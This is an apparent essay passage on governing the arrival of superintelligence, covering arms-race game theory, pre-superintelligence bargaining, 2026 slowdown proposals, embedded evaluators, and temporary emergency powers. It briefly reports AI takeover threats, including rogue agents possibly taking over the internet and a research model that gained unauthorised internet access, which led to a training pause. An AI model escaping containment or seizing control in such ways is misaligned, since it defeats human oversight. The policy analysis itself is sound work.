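Under the first set of payoffs, a state does better by racing whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise these payoffs. They lower the value of a joint race because of its catastrophic risks, and the value of racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. They raise the value of joint restraint because cooperation limits those risks and may also ease military tension. Under the revised payoffs, a state should hold back if it expects the other to do so. If it expects the other to race, it should still race, since racing gets it 1 and holding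 back gets it 0. Each state therefore needs assurance that the other will hold back, which makes inspections and penalties for cheating important.

### What cannot be hurried

Supporters of racing often argue that faster AI development speeds up safety research, because researchers get better models to study and better assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that many of the dangers need social remedies as well. Governments have to keep malicious groups from obtaining AGI. The United States and China have to agree on terms that would give the loser of a race no reason to start a war. Societies have to stop competition from pushing people to gradually transfer power to AI systems. Legislation is already slow and should ideally be based on wide discussion among politicians and the public, and customs and institutions also need time to adjust.

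Greenblatt hopes that AI systems could do decades of intellectual work in three months. They might draft an excellent treaty in an afternoon, but the draft would not give Chinese officials a reason to trust the United States to keep it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that language models can help people find common ground. But the models cannot agree to a treaty on people's behalf, because it is worth something only if the governments and populations concerned stand by it.

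Supporters of broad consent argue that the social work it requires should have begun earlier and that some of it will be impossible later. This is their reply to a defender of speed who accepts all the points above but concludes that consent can wait for calmer times.

### Why inclusion has its own deadline

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power after superintelligence. A country with a 20% chance of winning everything may prefer a guaranteed 20% share, and a country with an 80% chance may prefer a guaranteed 80%. They could therefore agree in advance to divide power and resources, but once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share.

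The preference depends on how much each additional slice is worth. Suppose the value, or utility, of a share is its square root, so that the first slice is worth far more than the last. A guaranteed 20% is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while a 20% chance of everything is worth only 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. The weaker country would accept a guaranteed share as small as 4%, because √0.04 is also 0.20. The stronger country's gamble is worth 0.80, so it would accept anything above 64%. Any deal that gives the weaker country between 4% and 36% leaves both better off than a gamble.

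The room for a deal shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer. This table uses the same square-root rule.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the rival would accept | Most the rival could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 64% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The opportunity for inclusion therefore shrinks gradually, and most of it is gone before superintelligence arrives. If the leader's chances rise from 80% to 95% in a year, the most its rival could obtain falls from 36% to 10%. A leader that expects to pull further ahead thus has a reason to delay negotiations.

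If utility is linear, so that every slice is worth as much as the one before, the preference for a sure share disappears. A guaranteed 20% and a 20% chance of everything are both worth 0.20, and no division makes both countries better off. A government that mainly wants security and prosperity for its citizens probably values the first slice most, but a leader who wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with one ideology might not. Even with linear utility, a deal could be worthwhile if racing is itself dangerous. If a race has a 10% chance of destroying everything, the countries' chances of winning fall to 18% and 72%. An agreement that avoids this risk gives them another 10% to divide.

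A treaty would be hard to enforce because the winner's reason for signing disappears when it wins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* grants that making a promise of future generosity credible would be very challenging, though AI might help. A treaty that offers only that promise is probably worth little. To be reliable, a treaty would have to give the weaker side something before the race ends, such as joint control over some of the computers.

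The bargain also leaves out anyone who has no chance of winning, because by the same formula a country or an ordinary voter with a 0% chance would accept a 0% share. Acting only from self-interest, the United States and China might divide the future between them without asking Kenya or their own citizens. Only the moral claim gives them a reason to include people who can neither win nor obstruct.

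Similar deadlines apply inside a country. Nearly every American might now support rules to stop a tiny group from seizing the government. Once it becomes clear who could gain such power, those people will fight the rules. AI researchers can still influence companies by refusing to work for them, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that they will lose most of this influence when AI automates their jobs.

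This weakens the practical claim, because narrow decisions fail only while the people left out can obstruct them. A group with an obedient AI workforce and army might enforce its decisions for a very long time. Exclusion is self-defeating, if at all, mainly in the early period, when staff can still resign and rivals can still retaliate, so people who want a share in later decisions need to secure it then.

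### Karpf's reply to Amodei

In September 2026 Dave Karpf, who writes about the internet and politics, argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) that the AI industry could not be trusted to regulate itself. He was replying to Amodei, who five days earlier had called for the industry to pace its progress, with outside evaluators working inside each company. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers of AI worse, and believes that Amodei's concern is sincere. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

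Much of Karpf's criticism concerns the evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal. Pay is part of the problem. Karpf reports seeing entry-level jobs at Anthropic advertised at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply to join the company. If they earn the same, the money is likely to come from funders who have invested in Anthropic.

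Karpf proposes adversarial regulation instead. In a newsletter published the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that companies would slow themselves down if the law held them liable whenever their products hacked websites and regulators strictly enforced that liability.

This argument concerns who decides more than how many people decide. A regulator's leadership may be as small as a company's board, but elected politicians appoint it and courts can overrule it. Liability also avoids some of the delay of broad deliberation, since a legislature does not have to settle in advance how companies should make their products safe. Its main limitation is that it relies on the fear of paying for harm. That fear may be enough to deter careless hacking, but it is much less reliable against a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to sue, or against a company that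 expects superintelligence to put it beyond the reach of the courts.

### Whether wider participation is the right remedy

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to participate directly in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation meets no real need for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, and uses resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also considers it morally short-sighted and the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. Himmelreich would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

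A nurse on night shifts cannot attend weekly consultations about model updates, but a company's lobbyist can. More participation might therefore give more influence to people who already have plenty. Choosing participants by lot and paying them would reduce this problem, but it would still make no sense to convene an assembly for every technical choice.

The other objections are weaker for successor systems than for ordinary software. Choosing whom a workforce of very capable machines will obey is closer to writing a constitution than to selling a spreadsheet, so the case for requiring a public mandate is stronger. Public participation also wouldn't duplicate an existing institution if, as now, company executives make most of these choices. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common sceptical arguments that they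 consider plausible but mistaken, though they grant that democratisation may have drawbacks.

Himmelreich's remedy, a capable regulator that answers to elected politicians, is compatible with much of the case for consent. It might satisfy Karpf, and could act faster than an assembly. But this kind of inclusion cannot be postponed either, because the regulator would need legal powers and expert staff before an intelligence explosion began.

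### The power of holdouts

If a decision needs everyone's agreement, anyone can block it. Suppose twenty governments must approve a treaty and each is 95% likely to do so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty approve is only 36%. The last to sign can also demand a large reward, since the others get nothing unless it signs. A company or country that profits from the absence of rules may refuse altogether. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary moratoria would work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and without verification each state would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

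Defenders of consent can answer that broad agreement need not be unanimous. A legislature can bind a dissenting minority, and a group of states can impose sanctions on a country that stays outside. Some holdouts can also block a project already. If China could wreck an American project by sabotage, a seat at the negotiations would give it a peaceful way to use that power. But granting seats on this basis favours countries with missiles and skilled hackers over countries that may have just as much to lose.

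### Narrow decisions that turn out well

The public often accepts decisions that it had no part in making. In May 1997, five days after a general election, the new British government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates without ministers' approval. Only a handful of people had made the decision. The main opposition party objected at first but later accepted it. If a small group handles the arrival of superintelligence competently, people may be so relieved that they don't object to having been left out.

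Research on perceived legitimacy gives this objection some support. Wielinga and Buijsman discuss a 2022 study by Martin and Waldman of how people judge decisions made by algorithms. A good outcome made a decision seem more legitimate when the reasons behind it were acceptable, but did not make it seem legitimate when the reasons were arbitrary or morally dubious. In a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues, explaining how an algorithm divided goods did not make people think it fairer. Letting them discuss and change the division did, even though 80% of the groups left it as it was. Perhaps people valued the chance to be heard, or perhaps they tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm's division was a good one.

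Small decisions by algorithms are a weak guide to how people would react to a change of this size, but the studies suggest that people can come to accept a decision made by a few if it goes well and the deciders had respectable reasons. A company cannot be sure in advance that its decision will go well, and outsiders cannot check its reasons if it decides in secret. British voters could also watch the Bank's performance for years, and Parliament could have taken the power back at any time. People who live under a locked-in decision may be unable to reverse it, and their acquiescence would then be poor evidence that they approve.

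## The case for slowing AI development so that deliberation can keep up

Advocates of slowing development treat the length of the critical window as a choice, whereas defenders of speed and defenders of consent both tend to treat it as fixed. The interval between a model and its successor depends on how many chips developers use, how soon they put a new model to work on research, and whether any law restrains them. Governments could change all three. If they slowed development enough, a legislature or a citizens' assembly could debate the alignment target before anyone had to choose it.

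During 2026, politicians, executives and employees in the United States proposed measures to slow AI development that varied widely in strength. The table compares five proposals. The last column shows whether each provides for public deliberation or only for testing whether a model is dangerous.

| Proposal | Time it would buy | Who would hold the brake | Deliberation or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
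| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Ten years | The American and Chinese governments | Open research, which the public could follow and debate |
| The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* | None directly | Nobody yet | Neither |
| Amodei's proposed legislation | About four months from a 60-day wait | A government agency | Testing |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None | Each company | Testing, through audits |
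| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | As long as the law stood | Congress and a new federal department | A vote in Congress to lift the ban |

### A treaty to delay superintelligence

The ten-year delay in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, depends on a deal between the United States and China. Each government will fear that the other is cheating, so much of the plan is meant to make cheating visible or useless. The deal restricts what developers may do with the computing clusters that train frontier models, and each side verifies that the other complies. Research is open, which makes it harder to build up a secret lead and lets outsiders judge whether a system is safe. Large data centres are located where the other side could get at them if the deal failed, so a government that broke the deal would have to expect to lose some of the computing power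 it needed to win.

AI keeps improving under Plan A, mostly because computing power continues to grow. The governments hold back better algorithms, which would let developers get more out of the same chips. This is meant to let alignment research get ahead of capabilities research.

A decade would leave time for at least two American presidential elections and many citizens' assemblies. The openness also matters for deliberation, because people can hardly debate research they aren't allowed to see. A ban in American law could last just as long, but it would not bind Chinese developers. Plan A needs China's agreement because it would bind them too.

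### A request for the option to slow down

The staff letter *Pacing the Frontier* is much more modest. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it with comments from signatories. The first 1,224 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not call for a slowdown itself. They gave as their reason that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem: company leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may be necessary, but none can risk going first.

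Asking only for the option let people sign even if they disagreed about when to use it. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, thought it was far too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as badly as experts disagree about AI, the authorities would close it immediately. Mowshowitz shares some of his complaints but thinks stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures. He also argues that a brake must be prepared in advance, because there will be no time to build a good one once people agree they need it.

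The letter leaves open who would decide to use the brake. Jason Wolfe, who signed it while at OpenAI, wants democratic processes, rather than individual companies, to set the pace of progress. He would start by requiring companies to disclose more about their training runs, their internal use of models and the speed of their progress, since voters and legislators cannot decide well without that information.

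### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). He proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Democratic governments and the industry would then govern the pace of development together. The United States would also seek coordination with China while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would also give outside evaluators access.

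In November, Amodei outlined legislation that would require some of this. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test it, and embedded evaluators would check that the company's safeguards worked as described. The government could block training as well as release.

The speed limit is a separate rule that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help with AI research. It would apply only to significantly more capable models, and an agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

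A 60-day wait delays each generation by less than 60 days, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose the new model would let them work one and a half times as fast. In 60 days with the old model, they do what would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 20 days. Over six such generations, the delay adds up to 120 days.

Those numbers are only an illustration, but Gould and Bostock get a similar total of 126 days from the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model of AI progress. For a 14-day wait, the delay is 37 days. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. All these estimates depend on the same family of models, so their rough agreement is weak evidence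 that they are right. Lifland also stresses that his are medians of very wide ranges.

Amodei had hoped in September that pacing might add a year or two. Four months is much less than that, and much less than Congress usually needs to pass a major law. However, the agency could extend the wait, and Lifland thinks it should be longer from the start.

Congress would have to debate and pass the legislation, which gives it some democratic authority. But the agency would then decide whether a model was safe enough. The five principles don't require anyone to ask whether the public wants the model or what values it should be given.

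### A promise and a prohibition

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no speed limit. President Trump signed it on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use.
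- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text allows for future laws but creates no legal requirements for now. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

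In his November essay, Amodei says the accord calls for steps similar to embedded evaluators. The resemblance is loose, since an auditor can assess a company's controls without an employee's access to its work. A board committee could halt a dangerous model, but it is still part of the company that wants to sell the model. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

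Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason* objects that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

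Under Amodei's proposal, a company can eventually proceed unless the government stops it, whereas under a ban it would have to persuade legislators to change the law, and voters could take part in that debate. The new department would still have to make many narrow decisions, such as whether a particular system had a forbidden trait.

### Pauses that have already happened

OpenAI has shown that a leading company can stop work for short periods. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In its November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access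 and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The September pause does not seem to have hurt the business much. Basu notes that on 29 September, during the pause, OpenAI unveiled a range of new products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in funding. Anthropic has since delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced this delay and its 14-day wait.

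Companies may have accepted these pauses because they caused so little delay. Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research and sales continue in the meantime. OpenAI also chose when to stop and restart, and neither of its pauses required a competitor to do the same. They are good evidence that engineers can halt a training run and repair a safeguard, but weak evidence about whether a company would accept a year's delay. Nobody used them to consult the public.

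Governments can act quickly too. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that the US government can hold back a finished model without new legislation. But a few officials made the decisions, and restricting access to a model is easier than checking what a company does with it internally.

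### Rivals who keep going

A national law would largely solve the prisoner's dilemma between American companies by binding all of them at once, but it would not bind China. Amodei rejects a general pause partly for this reason, arguing that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He still thinks the United States has room for some delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as tighter controls on chips.

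This is a good reply for short delays. A country nine months ahead could slow down for four months and still be five months ahead, but a ten-year slowdown would require its rival's cooperation.

Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The United States would risk using up part of its lead and getting nothing in return. Lifland accepts this risk because he thinks the American lead is too short to make superintelligence safe anyway.

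Others think the danger is too close to wait for a treaty. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano believes AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right, a slow negotiation with China could finish too late. A domestic pause could start sooner, but it would have to last until alignment and security had improved enough, and nobody knows how long that would take.

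### Inspectors and what they can see

Any agreed slowdown depends on someone checking that developers comply. Embedded evaluators could notice things a company would leave out of a written report, such as staff ignoring a warning or using a restricted model. But the public has to trust the evaluators, and Karpf doubts that people who might later want a job at the company would be strict. If the company can also decide what the evaluators publish, as Anthropic did with much of METR's evidence, outsiders have to trust the company as well.

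International inspectors would probably find large data centres easier to monitor than ideas. If someone discovered an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, limits on giant clusters would be of little use. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, but its open research could spread such a discovery around the world. Some critics would therefore restrict what researchers may publish and have the United States and China place inspectors in each other's laboratories.

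But under that arrangement, both governments would learn about the dangerous algorithm, and either could run it in secret. The public would also be less able to judge whether the slowdown was working. If only officials with security clearances could discuss a ten-year delay, there would be plenty of time for deliberation but very little information to base it on.

Governments can rely less on trust if they develop better technical checks. IFP recommends that the United States use its existing AI talks with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technology. This work would be useful even if the two governments never agreed on a slowdown, and it has to begin well before they need it.

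### If the treaty breaks down

An agreement between two countries to halt AI development might collapse after five years. Both would have far more computing power by then, so the race could resume faster than before. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI and then restart in a worse position. He prefers pacing, which means going faster when security is good and slower when institutions cannot cope, but complains that nobody has explained how it would work.

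Defenders of Plan A reply that progress on alignment would remain after the treaty ended. If researchers spent those five years learning how to control advanced systems, the renewed race would be less dangerous even though it was faster. The accessible data centres should also limit what either side could do with its extra chips, although threatening to seize or disable them might start a conflict.

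Another answer is to restrict computing power instead. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips to test them on. One supporter of this approach guesses that it could provide 15 to 30 more years. If the agreement then collapsed, both sides would have fewer chips but better algorithms, which no inspector could confiscate. Which plan is safer depends on whether extra chips or extra knowledge would speed up a renewed race more, and neither plan has had even a rough historical test that could settle this.

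### Who gains from the brake

The people who know enough to design rules for slowing AI development often work for companies those rules would affect. After the September essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Mandatory tests and audits could have some of that effect, since large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. Limits on the most capable models might also keep the current leaders ahead.

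Amodei's rivals still backed him. Altman agreed that the industry should control the pace of frontier AI development, and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote that Amodei was right. Their support is some evidence that the plan doesn't simply favour Anthropic. But Musk also sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, as Berkowitz points out, and all three men might gain from rules that kept newcomers out.

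The details of the proposals are better evidence than the motives of the people who make them. A waiting period would probably do the most harm to whichever company had the best new model. Amodei also says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that following the federal rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted protection from regulation would have little reason to ask for either. The remaining concern is that an agency will later have to define a "significantly" more capable model, when the companies know far more about the models than its staff do.

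### What the extra time is for

Extra time does not produce deliberation by itself. In the September essay, which Gibson (2026) reprints in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, Amodei warned that "we must make wise use of the time we gain". He wants risk prevention to catch up with capabilities, and the staff letter mentions addressing risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Specialists could do most of this work without consulting anyone else.

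Those specialists may now be able to get more done in a month than they used to. In his discussion of the letter, Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who used to think slowing down was pointless, and who still believes that a year's pause after GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing. The commentator changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers, and he now thinks six more months might decide how things turn out. This makes a late delay more valuable for safety, but it isn't a reason to use any of that time to involve the public.

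Supporters of deliberation would have to reserve some of the time that a slowdown provides. They could tie a pause to a particular task, such as a convention held during a month in which development stops. Or a law could make the end of a waiting period depend on a public decision as well as on test results. If only test results mattered, a company could pass every test and then train a successor toward an alignment target that nobody outside the company had discussed.

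## The case for temporary decisions under strict limits

Some people accept that a small group may have to act before consulting anyone else, but they want to limit what it can decide and how long its decisions last. For instance, a commerce secretary could block a company's release of a model for two weeks, but could not choose the alignment target of later systems. The order would then lapse unless a broader body renewed it. This would allow a quick decision while making others wait only two weeks for a say.

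The case for temporary decisions depends largely on what happens when the fortnight ends, because many temporary government powers have outlived the emergencies that justified them. An expiry date also works better for a decision to restrict access to a model, which can be reversed, than for one that spreads knowledge of how to build it.

### Competing by proxy

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who now wants a pause, earlier proposed a way for people to deliberate slowly while competition continues. He distinguishes deliberation, in which people learn, argue and work out what they want, from competition, in which they make money, campaign for office and fight wars. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever ideas spread best and to delegate to whichever kind of AI is available first. Christiano fears that AI will speed up competition so much that people end up with values they would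 never have chosen on reflection.

Christiano would separate deliberation from competition, because he thinks rivals can't be counted on to stop competing until they have finished deliberating. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, would have to stop fighting and also stop any economic activity that could give one of them an advantage later. Under his proposal, each would instead have an AI system that earned money, gathered resources and kept its owner safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob could take years to decide what they wanted, then tell their systems how to use the resources. If both systems were competent, neither person would lose by thinking slowly.

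This scheme requires very little to be settled early. Alice only needs to tell her system to protect her and keep her options open. But the system must be roughly as good at competing as Bob's, and it must be aligned with her, since a misaligned system would compete with her too. So someone must already have made the riskiest early decisions about successor systems and got them right. People without a capable system of their own would also have no protection.

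Christiano also warns that people can use many of the same methods to argue honestly and to manipulate, so Bob might try to become cleverer faster to manipulate Alice. And if they talk slowly, it may become obvious who is winning before they have agreed on anything, which would give the winner less reason to compromise. To deal with this, Christiano suggests a quick, minimal agreement. Alice and Bob could promise to avoid finding out who is ahead until they have settled the rest, or to divide everything later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed without knowing who was ahead. He admits that these ideas are odd and that he has no full solution.

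### Whether people would think well without rivals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophy and AI, doubts that people would deliberate well if nothing forced them to. Good habits of reasoning spread from the European Enlightenment largely through conquest, or because other societies copied them to avoid conquest or to catch up in living standards. Dai suspects that people hold beliefs partly to signal who they are, so beliefs drift like fashions. In the past, groups that happened to find better habits displaced the others, but nothing would correct the drift if AI systems did the competing.

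Christiano replies that he sees little evidence that societies decline permanently when property is secure and life is comfortable. Violence and insecure property contributed to many of the declines that did occur. Dai answers with signs of decline today, including personal attacks in local policy debates and acquaintances who became certain that the 2020 American election was stolen. But people were competing as hard as ever when these things happened, so the examples are weak evidence of what people would do if competition stopped.

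The two also disagree about the stakes. Dai guesses that bad deliberation could easily lose more than half of the value the future might hold. Christiano guesses that about 10% would be lost to mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to mistakes that are harder to avoid. Nobody has data that could test either figure.

They disagree less about the danger of lock-in. Christiano thinks most of the avoidable loss would come from people permanently committing to a mistaken view, and he would restrict some of the binding commitments that AI makes possible. He concedes that this is paternalistic. The restrictions would apply to large groups as well as small ones, because a global assembly could make a permanent mistake just as five executives could.

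### A month to write the rules

Decoupling requires aligned AI, so it can't help with decisions made before aligned AI exists. The philosopher William MacAskill has sketched a procedure for that period. The United States would promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for one month when an intelligence explosion was about to begin, and hold an international convention during that month.

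A panel of leading experts would decide when that point had come, guided by AI benchmarks, investment figures and economic statistics. MacAskill wants the threshold to fall before AI poses a serious risk of takeover and while other countries still have some leverage over the leader, such as the ability to withhold essential equipment. He also wants it to fall late enough for politicians to see what is coming and for AI to be of real help to the delegates.

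Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not try to steal model weights. The delegates would draft treaties on subjects that have few rules today, including who may have superintelligence, how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police, who may use resources in space, and what rights digital beings have. The experts and the American government would decide only that the month had begun, leaving everything else to the convention.

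Setting a threshold helps politically because gradual acceleration gives politicians no obvious day to act. A planned convention would also give researchers a reason to start drafting now. The conference that completed the United Nations Charter in 1945 took two months, but the great powers had prepared much of the text the year before. MacAskill adds that AI researchers could help enforce the American promise by agreeing to stop work if the government broke it.

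He acknowledges several weaknesses:

- The United States would probably control the result, while other countries gave advice. MacAskill compares this to the UN Charter, which he says Americans wrote almost entirely. He considered giving other countries more power but thought it politically unrealistic.
- The leader needs to be more than a month ahead, and a pause gives its rivals another month in which to steal its models.
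- The timing suits an explosion that builds up over months or a few years. If it took only days, the delegates would arrive too late.
- The treaties might mean little once the United States was powerful enough to ignore them. MacAskill suggests they could require an international project to carry out further AI development.

An American pause would bind every American company, so only the country's lead over China would matter. That makes the need for a lead less serious than it looks, and American control is a bigger problem. If the United States can write the treaties and later ignore them, consulting China won't make it secure, and it may still prefer sabotage. An international project would help only if the other countries had real control over its computers before the month ended.

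The threshold may also be hard to set. One panel might conclude from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, and from Amodei's statement that recursive self-improvement is beginning, that the moment has already arrived, while another might see a false alarm. One reader of MacAskill's proposal worried that developers could reach the chosen benchmarks without an intelligence explosion following. A false alarm would waste only a month, but governments might then ignore the next warning.

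### Renewing a pause, renewing a hold on power

A month is very little time for so many treaties. MacAskill argues in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that the first pause only has to last long enough for people to see whether they need a second. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on track to reach one of the best possible futures, whatever that turns out to be. The leading country might extend a one-month pause by another month, then by several more. Each time, it would know more and have better AI advice. Similarly, a convention might write a constitution that lasted only a year, after which delegates would renegotiate it.

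Asking for one month is easier than asking for thirty years. But a commenter on the essay notes that people who want fast progress will see the first month as the start of a very long ban. Supporters who openly hope to extend it may find it harder to get even one month.

How long the extensions would last depends on how quickly people can think. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a "Long Reflection", a period of careful thought before humanity transforms the universe. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that if AI did much of the intellectual work, a few years of reflection might achieve more than a thousand years of unaided thought. One reader objects that a long chain of reasoning accumulates errors unless people test it against the world, and would prefer that humanity reflect while it expands.

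MacAskill also describes a harmful version of the same process, which he calls lock-in escape velocity. The leaders of a world government who are fairly sure of staying in power for 10 years could use that time to make another 20 likely, then use the 20 to secure 40. They don't need to plan for permanent rule at the outset, and society may pass the point of no return long before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

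The growing length of the terms is the main danger, because longer terms give everyone else fewer opportunities to remove the leaders. Suppose the leaders are certain of their first ten years and have a 90% chance of securing each term after that. If each term is twice as long as the last, they need five renewals to rule for 630 years, and their chance of getting all five is 59%. If every term lasts ten years, they need 62 renewals to rule for as long, and their chance is about 0.1%.

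This arithmetic applies to well-meaning leaders too. Another commenter on *Bootstrapping to viatopia* observes that constitutions lasting a month, then a year, then longer could gradually lead to lock-in. The commenter also questions whether reflection builds on itself as power does. Power helps people gain more power, but it is less clear why a little reflection should make people want more. They might get bored, or conclude after a month that their original views were right.

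A convention could stop temporary decisions from becoming permanent by keeping every term short and having people who gain nothing from renewal decide whether to grant it. It could also make each renewal harder to get than the one before.

### A rising bar for renewal

The American constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed such a rule in 2004, in response to terrorism. The executive could declare an emergency alone, but only for about a week if the legislature was in session. Legislators could then continue it for two months by a simple majority. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority than the last. The last column of the table shows how many opponents could end the emergency in a chamber of 100 if everyone voted.

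| Stage | Majority needed | Opponents who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| First two months after the executive's week | More than 50% | 50 |
| Next two months | 60% | 41 |
| Next two months | 70% | 31 |
| Each later two months | 80% | 21 |

Ackerman worried that politicians would be afraid to vote against emergency powers after an attack. His rule lets a fairly small minority end them once the first panic has passed. He would also give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the government. South Africa's constitution contains a milder version of the voting rule. An emergency there lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, each extension lasts at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the members.

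For AI, this rule could favour speed or caution, depending on what happens when a measure lapses. If Congress had paused AI training, 21 senators friendly to an AI company could eventually end the pause. If Congress had instead given companies temporary permission to train, 21 cautious senators could end the training.

It also fits badly with MacAskill's hope that a short pause will grow. A pause would need steadily wider support to survive, and 60 votes in the American Senate are hard to get on almost any issue. Supporters of long pauses may have to choose between a rule that stops bad governments from holding on to power and one that gives good governments more time.

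### How temporary powers last

About nine in ten modern constitutions specify who may declare an emergency and what extra powers follow, according to *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*. The study compares what governments did during emergencies with what their constitutions allowed, and identifies 115 of 853 declarations (about 13%) as unlawful. Written limits therefore fail fairly often, though the figure does not measure how much harm the governments did. A government can also abuse its powers lawfully if its constitution is loose enough.

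Declaring an emergency is often a choice. Bjørnskov reports in *State of Emergency* that, of the governments with emergency provisions, half used them during the Covid-19 pandemic and half did not.

Greater emergency powers also don't seem to produce better results. A statistical comparison of natural disasters, adjusted for the number of people affected, found more deaths where executives gained more power by declaring an emergency. Basic rights also tended to suffer more where declaring one was easier. This is only a correlation, and badly run countries may both give their leaders wide powers and handle disasters poorly. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a government needs very broad powers to act well in a crisis.

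A state of emergency can expire without ending all the powers it created, as happened in France. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency for 12 days. Parliament extended it six times, once for about seven months, and it lapsed in November 2017. By then, parliament had written several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

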